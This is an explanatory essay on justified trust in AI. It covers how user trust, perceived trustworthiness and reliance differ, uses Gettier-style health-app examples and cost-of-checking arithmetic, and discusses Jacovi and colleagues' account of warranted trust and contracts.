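# Justified trust in AI: matching what users believe to how trustworthy a system is

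## Trust, trustworthiness and justified belief

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, because the user expects it to do what is wanted. Trustworthiness is the extent to which the system actually does what the user trusts it to do. The two can differ, since a person may trust a poor system or refuse to trust a good one. A person may also trust a good system without having a good reason. The study of justified trust concerns when a user's belief that a system is trustworthy is both true and held for good reasons. Its vocabulary comes mostly from research on organisations and automation, and its account of good reasons comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and the justification of belief.

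The problem is older than present-day AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated machinery, begins with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

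### Four concepts that come apart

Someone who says "I trust this app" may mean that the app is good, that they think it is good, that they are willing to depend on it, or simply that they use it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) arranges these as a sequence in which any step can fail. It starts with actual trustworthiness. Nobody can observe this directly, so users judge it from cues, which are things they notice and take as signs of how trustworthy a system is. That judgment is perceived trustworthiness, and it influences trust. Trust then influences reliance, the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

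Actual trustworthiness depends on the use, the time and what the user requires. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish it from a system's characteristics, such as its accuracy on a given set of data. A diagnostic system with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might reasonably require 95%. Two people with the same requirement can also get different performance. In another of their examples, a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both want a system that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. The system is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it is trustworthy for the first person but not for the second, and this difference doesn't come from either person misjudging it.

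People can misjudge how trustworthy a system is in either direction. The Royal Majesty's crew thought a failed navigation system was working, so they perceived it as trustworthy when it was not. People make the opposite error when they watch an algorithm make a mistake and then rate it lower than its record deserves, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion.

A user can also rate a system highly and still not trust it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose work underlies most later definitions of trust, argue in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people differ in their propensity to trust, a stable, general willingness to trust others even before knowing them. Someone might agree that a driverless taxi is safer than most human drivers and still be unwilling to ride in one. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial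 intelligence* that people's ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of how much they trust it, and they also give propensity as one reason.

Control room operators fairly often trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People who trust a system may also still do the job themselves when a failure would have serious consequences.

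People may rely on something they do not trust because they are short of time or are going along with colleagues. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a co-worker he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the co-worker for harming him. An office worker whose employer has removed every alternative to a chatbot relies on it whatever she thinks of it. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. Some researchers would call that persuasion, not reliance. Schlicker and colleagues still expect trust and reliance generally to rise together, but how often people use a system does not measure how much they trust it.

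Authors use these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measurement, treats "actual trust" and a system's trustworthiness as the same thing, although the division above separates them. Philosophers tend to define trust more strictly than psychologists do. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats the philosopher Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust is the kind of reliance that someone can betray or at least let down, and by that test an app can only disappoint. Some philosophers conclude that trust in AI is a confusion. Research on users mostly uses a weaker definition of trust, willingness to be vulnerable, which leaves open whether the trusted thing could betray anyone.

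### What trustworthiness consists of

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of the characteristics of a trustworthy person, some with as many as ten entries, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted person wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a manager who consistently follows the single principle of profit at all costs has integrity in this sense only if the person trusting him accepts that principle.

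Their example is a junior employee judging a possible mentor. A mentor who knows the profession and the company's politics is able to help, but he may not do so. A reputation for honourable dealing suggests integrity, but an honourable mentor may know too little to be useful. Even if he has both ability and integrity, the employee might not confess a mistake to him, because a mentor with no particular attachment to her might use the confession to benefit the company at her expense. A mentor who is fond of her but inept could also do damage by telling the wrong people. Each quality can be present without the others, and the lack of any one can undermine trust.

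Being predictable is not enough to make someone trustworthy. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody brings him any.

Lee and See apply the scheme to machines. Ability becomes performance, which is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability. Integrity becomes process, which is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. They add that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile, while trust based on several can withstand occasional failures.

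The translation works well for performance but less well for benevolence and integrity. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, remark that these two "sit uneasily with non-agentive software", which seems right, at least for a program that has no wishes and no principles to keep. Purpose is most naturally read as concerning the people behind the system. Lee and See lean towards this reading when they write that operators often judge purpose by whether anyone has told them what the designer intended.

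Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, nevertheless keep all three for AI models. This makes sense because people want more from a system than accuracy. A health app could answer nearly every question correctly and still pass the questions on to advertisers. *Update Opacity* (2026) draws the same distinction using European policy terms, in which "trustworthy" includes privacy, accountability, transparency and human oversight as well as reliable performance. The paper also quotes a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way".

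### Belief, justification and luck

Suppose an app answers 1,000 health questions, 800 about common complaints such as colds and sprains and 200 about rare conditions. It answers 760 of the common questions (95%) and 100 of the rare ones (50%) correctly, for a total of 860 correct answers (86%). In what follows, these percentages are the app's true accuracy, and the people in the example don't know them unless stated.

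The sentence "this app is trustworthy" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the app is for and how well it must perform. If the requirement is nine correct answers in ten, the sentence is true for common questions and false for rare ones.

Whether a user *knows* that a statement is true is a further question. On the classical account, knowledge is justified true belief, so a person knows a statement if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out in its 2026 revision that the label "classical" is somewhat generous. Something like the account appears in Plato, but the people who spelled it out in the twentieth century were mainly its critics.

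The truth condition is there because nobody can know something false. Belief, in this account, means outright belief, which requires that the question be settled in the person's mind. A fan who thinks that the home team will probably win does not yet believe outright that it will. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. In the encyclopedia's example, William flips a coin and is confident, without any basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. A person can be justified in believing something without having argued for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they have never tried to prove it and would not know where to start. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some consider only what is available to the believer's own mind, above all the evidence, while others also count facts outside it, such as whether the way the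 person formed the belief usually leads to true ones.

Suppose three users of the health app each believe that it will answer at least nine in ten of their questions correctly.

The first user has a rare blood disorder and asks about little else. His belief is false, since the app gets half of such questions right. But a false belief can be justified, and he may have had decent reasons for his. Perhaps his doctor recommended the app, and the dozen answers he checked, all about colds and sprains, were correct.

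The second asks only about common complaints, and believes in the app because she finds its blue screen reassuring. Her belief is true but unsupported, like William's belief in tails. Suppose she had read an accurate test report but still believed in the app only because of its blue screen. Philosophers would say that she has justification *for* the statement, but that her belief is not justified because it is not based on the reasons she has.

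Explaining the third case requires an argument from *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). Gettier imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for believing it, but he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket and he based his belief on the coins in Jones's.

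Turri's recipe for producing such cases is to start with a justified but false belief and have the person deduce from it something that happens to be true. In the health app example, the third user asks only common questions. She reads a careful report by an independent laboratory, which found that an app with the same name and icon as hers answers 95% of common questions correctly. She believes this is the app on her phone, and deduces that her app answers 95% of them correctly. The laboratory actually tested another company's product, but she had no reason to suspect this. By coincidence, the figure for her own app is also 95%. Her belief about her app's accuracy is true and she has a good reason for it, but that reason has no connection with the app she is using.

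The obvious repair, a fourth condition that the belief must not rest on anything false, handles the third user and Smith but not every case. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of Barn County, where Henry drives through a district full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and correctly thinks that it is a barn. He has not inferred this from anything false, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows it. The equivalent for the health app would be an app store with forty counterfeits of a well-tested product, all identical to it on the screen. A user who recognises the icon and happens to download the genuine app has made no false assumption about what he has installed, but he was lucky to get the right one. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions since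 1963, and none has won general acceptance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust *justified* when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trusted party really is trustworthy. The man with the blood disorder may have justified trust that is not well-grounded, while the woman who likes blue has the reverse. The reader of the wrong report has trust that is both justified and well-grounded, but it is still flawed. The main accounts of justified trust disagree about what the flaw is and whether it should worry her so long as the answers are good.

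### Overtrust, undertrust and three measures of fit

Users usually trust a system to some degree rather than completely or not at all, so their trust can be slightly or badly out of line with what the system can do. Lee and See plot the system's capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability and leads people to rely on the system when they should not. Below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, and which leads people to reject help they could have used. Lee and See then give three ways to describe how well trust matches capability.

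*Calibration* is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is. In machine learning, the word also means the match between the confidence a model states or computes and how often it is right. This second kind of calibration describes only the model, so users could still trust a well-calibrated model far too much.

*Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of trustworthiness. When resolution is good, a change in trustworthiness brings a matching change in trust. Suppose an update raises the health app's accuracy on rare questions from 50% to 80%, so that its overall accuracy goes from 86% to 92%. A user whose estimate of overall accuracy rises only from 86% to 87% has poor resolution. Another user, who always guesses ten points too low, goes from 76% to 82%. Her resolution is perfect, but her calibration is poor both before and after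 the update. A study that measures only resolution or only calibration can therefore miss a defect in the other.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system or moments in time. Functional specificity is high when a user trusts each function according to how well it works. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows short-term changes in the system as well as long-term ones. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a virus-detection system that becomes less accurate as a virus mutates. A user who still trusted it as much as last year would have low temporal specificity.

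Matching trust to trustworthiness assumes that both can be measured on the same scale. This is nearly true for the accuracy of a question-answering app, since a user can guess what percentage of its answers are correct and someone else can measure it. For privacy or fairness, it is far from clear what the two numbers would be. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI ethics, concludes that the field still does not know what a successful match would look like in concrete measures and values. The idea of matching is therefore less exact for most things that people want from AI than it is for accuracy.

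Even for accuracy, a user's expectations can match the system's overall level but miss differences between questions. For example, a fourth user of the health app has seen its overall score and expects 86% of its answers to be correct, whatever the question.

| Kind of question | Number | Correct | Actual accuracy | User's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 760 | 95% | 86% | 9 points too low |
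| Rare | 200 | 100 | 50% | 86% | 36 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | 86% | none |

He undertrusts the app by 9 percentage points on the 800 common questions and overtrusts it by 36 points on the 200 rare ones. These errors cancel in the total because 800 × 9 equals 200 × 36. Over all questions, his calibration is perfect, and his belief that the app gets 86% right is true and may be thoroughly justified. But his trust lacks functional specificity. If he double-checks answers at the same rate throughout, he spends four-fifths of his effort on common questions, which produce only 40 of the app's 140 wrong answers, and one-fifth on the rare questions, which produce the other 100.

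The 86% figure is also specific to a mix of four common questions for every rare one. A patient with a rare disease who asks about it in nine of every ten questions would get correct answers from the same app about 54.5% of the time.

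## Why trust needs uncertainty and accepted vulnerability

A person can know how accurate an app is without trusting it. Someone who tests the health app for a magazine may know its accuracy to the percentage point, but if she never asks it about her own health, its wrong answers don't harm her. To trust the app, she would also have to accept the risk of being hurt by its mistakes. Many researchers conclude that the question of trust comes up only where something could go wrong.

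Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". When they wrote, companies had begun to let teams manage themselves, so supervisors could no longer watch everyone and had to trust people instead. In one of their examples, a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account and faces the repercussions if the employee mishandles it.

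In their view, the supervisor takes a risk only when she hands over the account, not when she is merely willing to. She hands it over if her trust in the employee outweighs the risk she sees in the situation. Some risks don't involve trust. A farmer who plants crops risks a lack of rain, but he doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable.

### Two conditions for risk

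In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to AI and give two conditions for trust. The user must regard some possible result of using the system as undesirable, and must think this result is possible but not certain. In their account, a user who perceives no risk does not trust the system.

Their example is a loan officer who uses an AI-generated credit score. If the score is wrong, the applicant may default. To trust the score, the officer must want to avoid a default and understand that the score could be wrong. The first condition would fail if she didn't care about defaults, as might happen if she earned the same commission whether or not the loan was repaid. The second would fail if she were certain the score was right, or if she knew it was wrong, in which case she would ignore it.

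People differ in what they consider undesirable. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop AI systems and seven who had been subject to decisions made with AI. Several associated risk with health or money, but one described feeling vulnerable when the dating app Tinder seemed to imply that they were ugly. A researcher who looked only at the type of application would probably have called a dating app harmless.

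Distrust also requires risk. Jacovi and colleagues define it as refusing to be vulnerable to a system because one believes it may fail, which differs from merely lacking trust. The magazine's tester has an opinion about the health app but neither trusts nor distrusts it, because nothing depends on whether she accepts its answers.

### Certainty and the cost of checking

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that as someone gains evidence for their expectations of another party and becomes more certain, they need to trust that party less. They also think that uncertainty allows people to speak of trusting an AI system, even if it has no motives or commitments.

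Evidence can make trust reasonable or remove the need for it, depending on what it is evidence about. A record of 95 correct answers in 100 gives a user a reason to trust the app's next answer, but leaves open whether that answer is right. If she looks the answer up in a medical handbook, she no longer needs to trust the app about it, though she may be trusting the handbook instead.

Some arithmetic shows why trust is useful. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer from the health app does a user 100 units of harm. Calling a pharmacist to check an answer takes time and trouble that she considers as bad as 10 units of harm, but the pharmacist catches every error before it does harm. She asks the same 1,000 questions as before, and the app gets wrong 40 of the 800 common ones and 100 of the 200 rare ones.

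| Answers she checks | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Rare questions only | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Common questions only | 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |

A check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of the error is greater than the cost of the check. With these figures, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. An unchecked answer costs her an average of 5 for a common question (5% of 100) and 50 for a rare one, so she should accept answers to common questions and call the pharmacist about rare ones.

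The user who knows only the app's overall score of 86% expects a 14% chance of error on every question. This is above the 10% threshold for checking, so he checks every answer and pays 10,000, which is 4,000 more than the cheapest policy would cost.

The policy with the smallest total loss still involves accepting a risk. The user who checks only rare questions knows that about 40 of the other 800 answers will be wrong, but not which ones, and she acts on all 800. She saves 8,000 in checks and loses 4,000 to errors. If she knew in advance which 140 answers were wrong, she would check only those, for 1,400, and would not need to trust the app at all.

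With different figures, trust can become pointless. If the app never made mistakes and she knew it, she would accept every answer without risk. If mistakes were harmless, as they might be when she asks trivia questions to pass the time, she could accept every answer even from an app that was always wrong. If checking took no time or effort, she would check everything, however good the app was. Her opinion of the app affects what she should do only when mistakes are possible and harmful, and checking takes time or effort.

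Some of the people Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that trust arises only when a task is too complex for a person to judge the system's recommendation. The usual definitions of trust mention risk and positive expectations but not this condition. The arithmetic suggests that the interviewees had a point about checking. But the task need not be complex, because a person also has reason to trust the system when a check is easy but takes all afternoon.

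### Trust as reduced monitoring

If trust saves people the effort of checking, perhaps trusting just means not checking. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) develop a view like this, which they call "trust as anti-monitoring". In the full form of this trust, a person relies on a system with little or no supervision because they believe it is trustworthy.

Ferrario and Loi illustrate their account of trust with four physicians who use a medical AI system. The first has used the system many times, learned its patterns of error and discussed its workings with the engineers, and now rarely checks it. This physician trusts the system in the full sense. A more careful colleague also believes that the system does what it promises, but still checks its output for mistakes. Ferrario and Loi call this belief without reduced monitoring "mere reflective trust".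 A third physician, an enthusiast, also rarely checks the system, but only because his peers praised it or its interface is easy to use. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no opinion of the system yet and checks everything.

On this account, the user who calls the pharmacist only about rare questions trusts the app only about common ones. That seems right, and researchers can count her calls more easily than they can find out how willing she is to be vulnerable.

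Checking often builds trust, since a person who has checked a hundred answers and found them correct will trust the next one more. Ferrario and Loi reply to this objection that checking raises her trust in later uses, not the trust she had while she was checking. Their reply works because their account is about how much someone trusts a system at a given time, and she trusted the system little while she was checking it, even if the answers turned out to be correct.

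Higher stakes are a bigger problem for the view that trust is reduced monitoring. Suppose the loss from a wrong answer rises from 100 to 300, perhaps because the user is now pregnant. The average loss from an unchecked answer to a common question rises from 5 to 15, which is more than the 10 she loses by checking, so she begins to check everything. She still believes that the app gets 95% of these questions right. On the reduced-monitoring view, her trust in the app has collapsed. For Mayer and colleagues, her trust may be unchanged but no longer enough for the greater risk. Their description seems better, because neither the app nor her opinion of it has changed. How often people check is therefore a fair way to compare their trust only if they have similar amounts to lose from errors and from checking. It would also mislead us about a physician who would happily accept a system's output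 but whose hospital requires him to review it.

Monitoring a machine is simpler than monitoring a person in one respect, because a person may resent being watched. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that closely watched employees may see the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate by cheating when they can, which gives the supervisor a reason to keep watching. A user can call a pharmacist to check an app's advice without provoking this reaction.

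### What experiments without stakes measure

Researchers often show people a model's answers, perhaps with an explanation of how it reached them, and ask them to rate their trust in it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if the task is trivial and a wrong answer has no consequences for the participants, these ratings measure neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the risk condition isn't met.

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that participants in a trust experiment must stand to lose something by trusting a bad system or distrusting a good one, and must know this. If the researcher wants them to demonstrate trust and not only report it, they must also be free to choose whether to rely on the machine. Miller starts from the trust fall, in which a person closes their eyes and falls backwards for others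 to catch. In the version for machines, participants first get to know a system, then choose whether to rely on its answer to a problem or solve the problem themselves.

Jacovi and colleagues examined how many existing tasks could support an experiment on trust. They imagined a person doing each task in ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets for research on explaining what models do, with advice from a model. They then sorted the datasets by effort and stakes. They measured effort by the average length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, because people depend more on a model when the reading would take them a long time. They set the threshold between low and high effort at around 774 tokens, a few minutes of reading. They judged stakes by whether a wrong answer would have bad consequences.

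Three of the seven datasets had no stakes. They contain short exercises in logical inference, common sense and reading comprehension, designed only to test how well models handle language. A fact-checking dataset, averaging 327 tokens, required too little effort. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that only two or three of the seven were suitable for studying trust. One of these, Evidence Inference, averages 4,761 tokens. The task is to read an article about a randomised trial and decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or did neither.

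Length is a rough measure of effort. A question about whether two medicines are safe together takes seconds to read but might take an hour to check. Jacovi and colleagues say that an easy task may require trust when the stakes are high, and that the stakes depend on how people use a model, not on the dataset. A different cut-off for length would change the number of suitable datasets, but the three language exercises would still have no stakes.

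Experiments with human participants usually include some risk, but it is often only pretend. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found 12 studies in which participants had nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 48 used virtual stakes, such as game points or a simulated car accident. Only 20 used real stakes (some used both), most often money. Eight of the 12 studies that used money offered only bonuses, so participants could miss out on a gain but not lose anything they already had.

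It is hard to frighten participants with simulated risks when they know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Part of the problem may be that researchers had not decided what they were measuring. Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust. They used 11 definitions, only three of which mentioned vulnerability.

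The problem has persisted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also lists missing risk and vulnerability among the faults of user studies. It raises the concern that participants in behavioural experiments, which made up 70% of the designs it covered, have artificial motives. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that most studies of reliance still use novices, and that about a third use a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Novices who play doctors in a study, for example, do not risk harming real patients.

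Low stakes may also change what participants do. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people with more to lose think harder, spot more errors and follow fewer bad recommendations, and that this scrutiny may lower their trust. If so, experiments with nothing at stake would tend to overstate how much people trust AI systems and how often they accept wrong answers in real use.

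Ratings from such experiments are still evidence of perceived trustworthiness. A participant who has seen a model answer fifty trivia questions can say how accurate she thinks it is. She might also be able to say whether she would let it choose her medicine. Her answer could in principle be a report of trust, since Mayer and colleagues hold that a person can be willing to take a risk without yet taking it. But people are poor at predicting this about themselves, and Miller notes that in experiments their ratings of trust do not match what they do. A rating for a task with no stakes, real or imagined, is best read as an opinion about the system's performance.

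### Users who see no risk

Jacovi and colleagues' definition implies that a user who has never thought that the health app might be wrong does not trust it, because she does not see a bad outcome as possible. Suppose she asks it the 200 questions about rare conditions and checks none of the answers. She loses 10,000 to errors that she could have caught for 2,000. If she had known about the errors, she could at least have decided which answers to check.

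The same would be true of some of the best-known cases of overtrust. If the crew of the Royal Majesty never considered that the navigation system might have failed, then strictly speaking they did not trust it at all, so they could not have trusted it too much.

Mayer and colleagues accept this implication. They borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who says people have *confidence* when they do not consider alternatives and *trust* when they choose something despite the possibility of disappointment. His example of confidence is "every morning you leave the house without a weapon". Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux apply the distinction to medicine. A patient with a mild illness is confident in the doctor's suggestion if they take the prescribed treatment without a second thought. A patient trusts the suggestion if they know the treatment may have serious side effects,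 look into the alternatives and then go ahead.

Ferrario and Loi can say that the unaware user has "simple trust", a disposition to rely on something without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy. They regard simple trust as defective but still count it as trust, which is closer to how most people would describe her.

The definition requires users to see a risk, which could mean thinking about it while using the system or, more loosely, acknowledging it if asked. Few people would deny that a health app can make mistakes, even if they never think about this while reading its answers. On the looser reading, most inattentive users therefore do trust the app, and the definition excludes only those who think it cannot be wrong. This reading is more sensible, because the strict one would make trust come and go with a person's attention.

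The choice of reading matters for research because Jacovi and colleagues recommend that anyone who measures trust first verify that users see both good and bad outcomes as realistic. If researchers dropped everyone who failed this test, they would miss the users in the most danger. They should instead report these users separately, because they need different help from users who pass. A user who thinks the app gets 90% of rare questions right needs a more accurate figure, while a user who has never thought about errors needs to learn that the app makes some before she can decide whether to accept them.

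### People who never chose the system

Someone applying for a loan may see the risk and be unable to do anything about it. Jacovi and colleagues mention applicants as well as loan officers. The risk for an applicant is that the bank will refuse a loan she deserves or charge too much interest, and she trusts the system if she believes it will work in her interest. But Jacovi and colleagues limit this to applicants who can choose whether to use the AI model. If the bank scores every application, she has that choice only if she can go to another bank.

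Other researchers treat a lack of choice similarly. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux write that a patient who follows a doctor's suggestion because there is no other option may be acting without trust. Ferrario and Loi imagine a physician who has read in a journal that a system performs well, but who is not free to supervise it, though he wishes he could. He has good reason to believe in the system, but he does not trust it in their full sense, because his belief is not why he leaves it unchecked.

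People without a choice may still trust. A patient with only one treatment available may be willing to take it, and a loan applicant may prefer the bank's scoring system to a loan officer who dislikes her accent. The definition from Mayer and colleagues allows for trust in such cases, since a person can be willing to be vulnerable to something she cannot control. One way to find out whether people trust a system is to ask what they would do if they could refuse it or check it. By this test, the applicant trusts the scoring system if she would choose it anyway, while the physician who wishes he could supervise the system does not trust it. If the applicant would refuse given the chance, the bank has imposed the vulnerability on her, and her signature on the application form does not mean that she accepts it.

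People in this position may also care less about the system than about whoever is using it. One job applicant told Vereschak and colleagues that there is "trust in the system and trust in those who use the system", and that employers should at least tell people when they are using one. The study interviewed only seven people in this position, recruited partly through colleagues and friends, so it cannot show how common this view is. The request is still reasonable, because an applicant can't trust or distrust an AI system if she doesn't know it is ranking her.

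Ferrario and Loi reach a similar position by argument. They say that a patient usually has to trust the physician and the AI system together. In their example, a system and a dermatologist disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The dermatologist looks at which parts of the image influenced the system most, sees that they are far from the lesion, and follows his own judgement. His patient is safer because he did not trust the system completely. Therefore, for the public to trust AI in medicine, at least some physicians must not trust it completely.

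Manzini and colleagues doubt that trust is always the right thing to ask for. They argue that assurances and guarantees should replace trust when people cannot judge the motives of those they deal with, particularly where the two sides may have conflicting interests. A hospital patient, for example, often knows nothing about the staff's motives but can depend on professional norms, certification and the law. A loan applicant and a bank often have conflicting interests, because the applicant wants a low rate and the bank wants a profitable one. If she cannot refuse to be scored by the bank's software, rules that bind the bank will protect her better than trusting the software.

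## The view that a system's trustworthiness must cause the trust

The user who read the wrong laboratory report had a true belief about her app and a good reason for it. But suppose a faulty update had halved the app's accuracy the day before. She would have believed the same thing, because the laboratory tested a different product. Her case lacks a causal link from the app's trustworthiness to her trust, which is part of the account of trust that Jacovi and colleagues give in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

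### Trust in a contract

Their definitions refer to a human (H), an AI model (M) and a contract (C), which is the specific thing that H trusts M to do.

- M is *trustworthy* to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H *trusts* M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H *distrusts* M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept vulnerability.
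- H's trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness to C causes it. This holds if someone could, in theory, change M's ability to maintain C and thereby change H's trust. Otherwise the trust is *unwarranted*.
- H's distrust is *warranted* if M's lack of trustworthiness to C causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

H must also see a risk, as described in the previous section. The contract can be an unwritten expectation, for instance that a health app won't reveal a user's pregnancy to an employer.

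Under these definitions, the person who thinks driverless taxis are safe but won't ride in one neither trusts nor distrusts them. Nobody can trust and distrust a system for the same contract, since that would mean both accepting and refusing the same vulnerability. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, prefer to treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can be high on both and pursue an opportunity while watching for trouble. They admit that few researchers have tested this idea. Many such cases can be explained more simply as trust and distrust for different contracts. For example, a user may trust the app to answer questions about sprains but distrust it to keep those questions private.

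Jacovi and colleagues argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI model should state the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do. Their example is a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Without further information, users seem to have no reason to trust it to be correct. If an explanation then shows that the model is right more often about some groups of people than about others, users can tell when to believe it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

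Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and it is right for 90% of employees and 10% of the self-employed. With equal numbers of each, it is right 50% of the time. A loan officer who knows these rates can be right 90% of the time by following its predictions for employees and assuming the opposite for the self-employed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model "to be correct" means trusting that the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

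Ferrario and Loi object that a user who learns to spot a model's errors uses the model better but does not make it more accurate. It is then unclear whether the trustworthy thing is the model or the user and model together. This seems correct for the loan officer, who gets her 90% by overruling the model half the time. The objection still supports stating the contract, because this model can fulfil "predicts repayment for employees" by itself but not the broader "predicts repayment".

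Separate contracts also allow for functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines, as being sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash when a document gets long or has several high-resolution images. He could rate his trust in the program for each task, but no single number would describe it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, non-discrimination and a high level of accuracy. They also want developers to state which contracts their models maintain, since users may otherwise assume one that the developer never intended to keep.

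### The polished interface

To explain the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model to make correct predictions because its interface looks professional. The interface does not make the predictions accurate, although good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a company with a large budget can pay for both. If an engineer damaged the model and left the interface alone, this user would trust it as much as before, so his trust is unwarranted. A user who had watched the model's performance would trust it less after the damage.

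The model in this example may be excellent, so a user's trust can be unwarranted even when the model is trustworthy and will not fail him. This was true of the second user of the health app, who trusted it because of its blue screen. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which a clinical tool's interface could increase doctors' confidence without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues contrast their definition with one they find in sociology, where trust in a person was *justified* if that person did not betray it. Sociologists judge by the result because people's intentions and circumstances are hard to disentangle. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may break it because they catch a cold. Jacovi and colleagues think a stricter, causal definition is possible for an AI model because it has no intentions and its capabilities are well defined. Their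 definition has a clear advantage for the health app. If two people trusted the app for identical reasons, judging by the result could make one of them justified and the other not, because one happened to ask a question that the app got wrong.

Other authors often blur or drop the causal requirement. Miller, who co-wrote the original paper, presents the idea as a table with two rows (trusted, distrusted) and two columns (trustworthy, not trustworthy), and labels all trust in a trustworthy machine "warranted trust". His text adds that trustworthiness must cause the trust, but the table doesn't separate out users who trust a trustworthy machine because they admire its interface. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on questionnaires, equates warranted trust with trust that matches trustworthiness. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*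 distinguishes the two, on the grounds that warranted trust should mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues divide warranted trust into two types by its cause. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, and *extrinsic* trust comes from its behaviour. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies to support her recommendations, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

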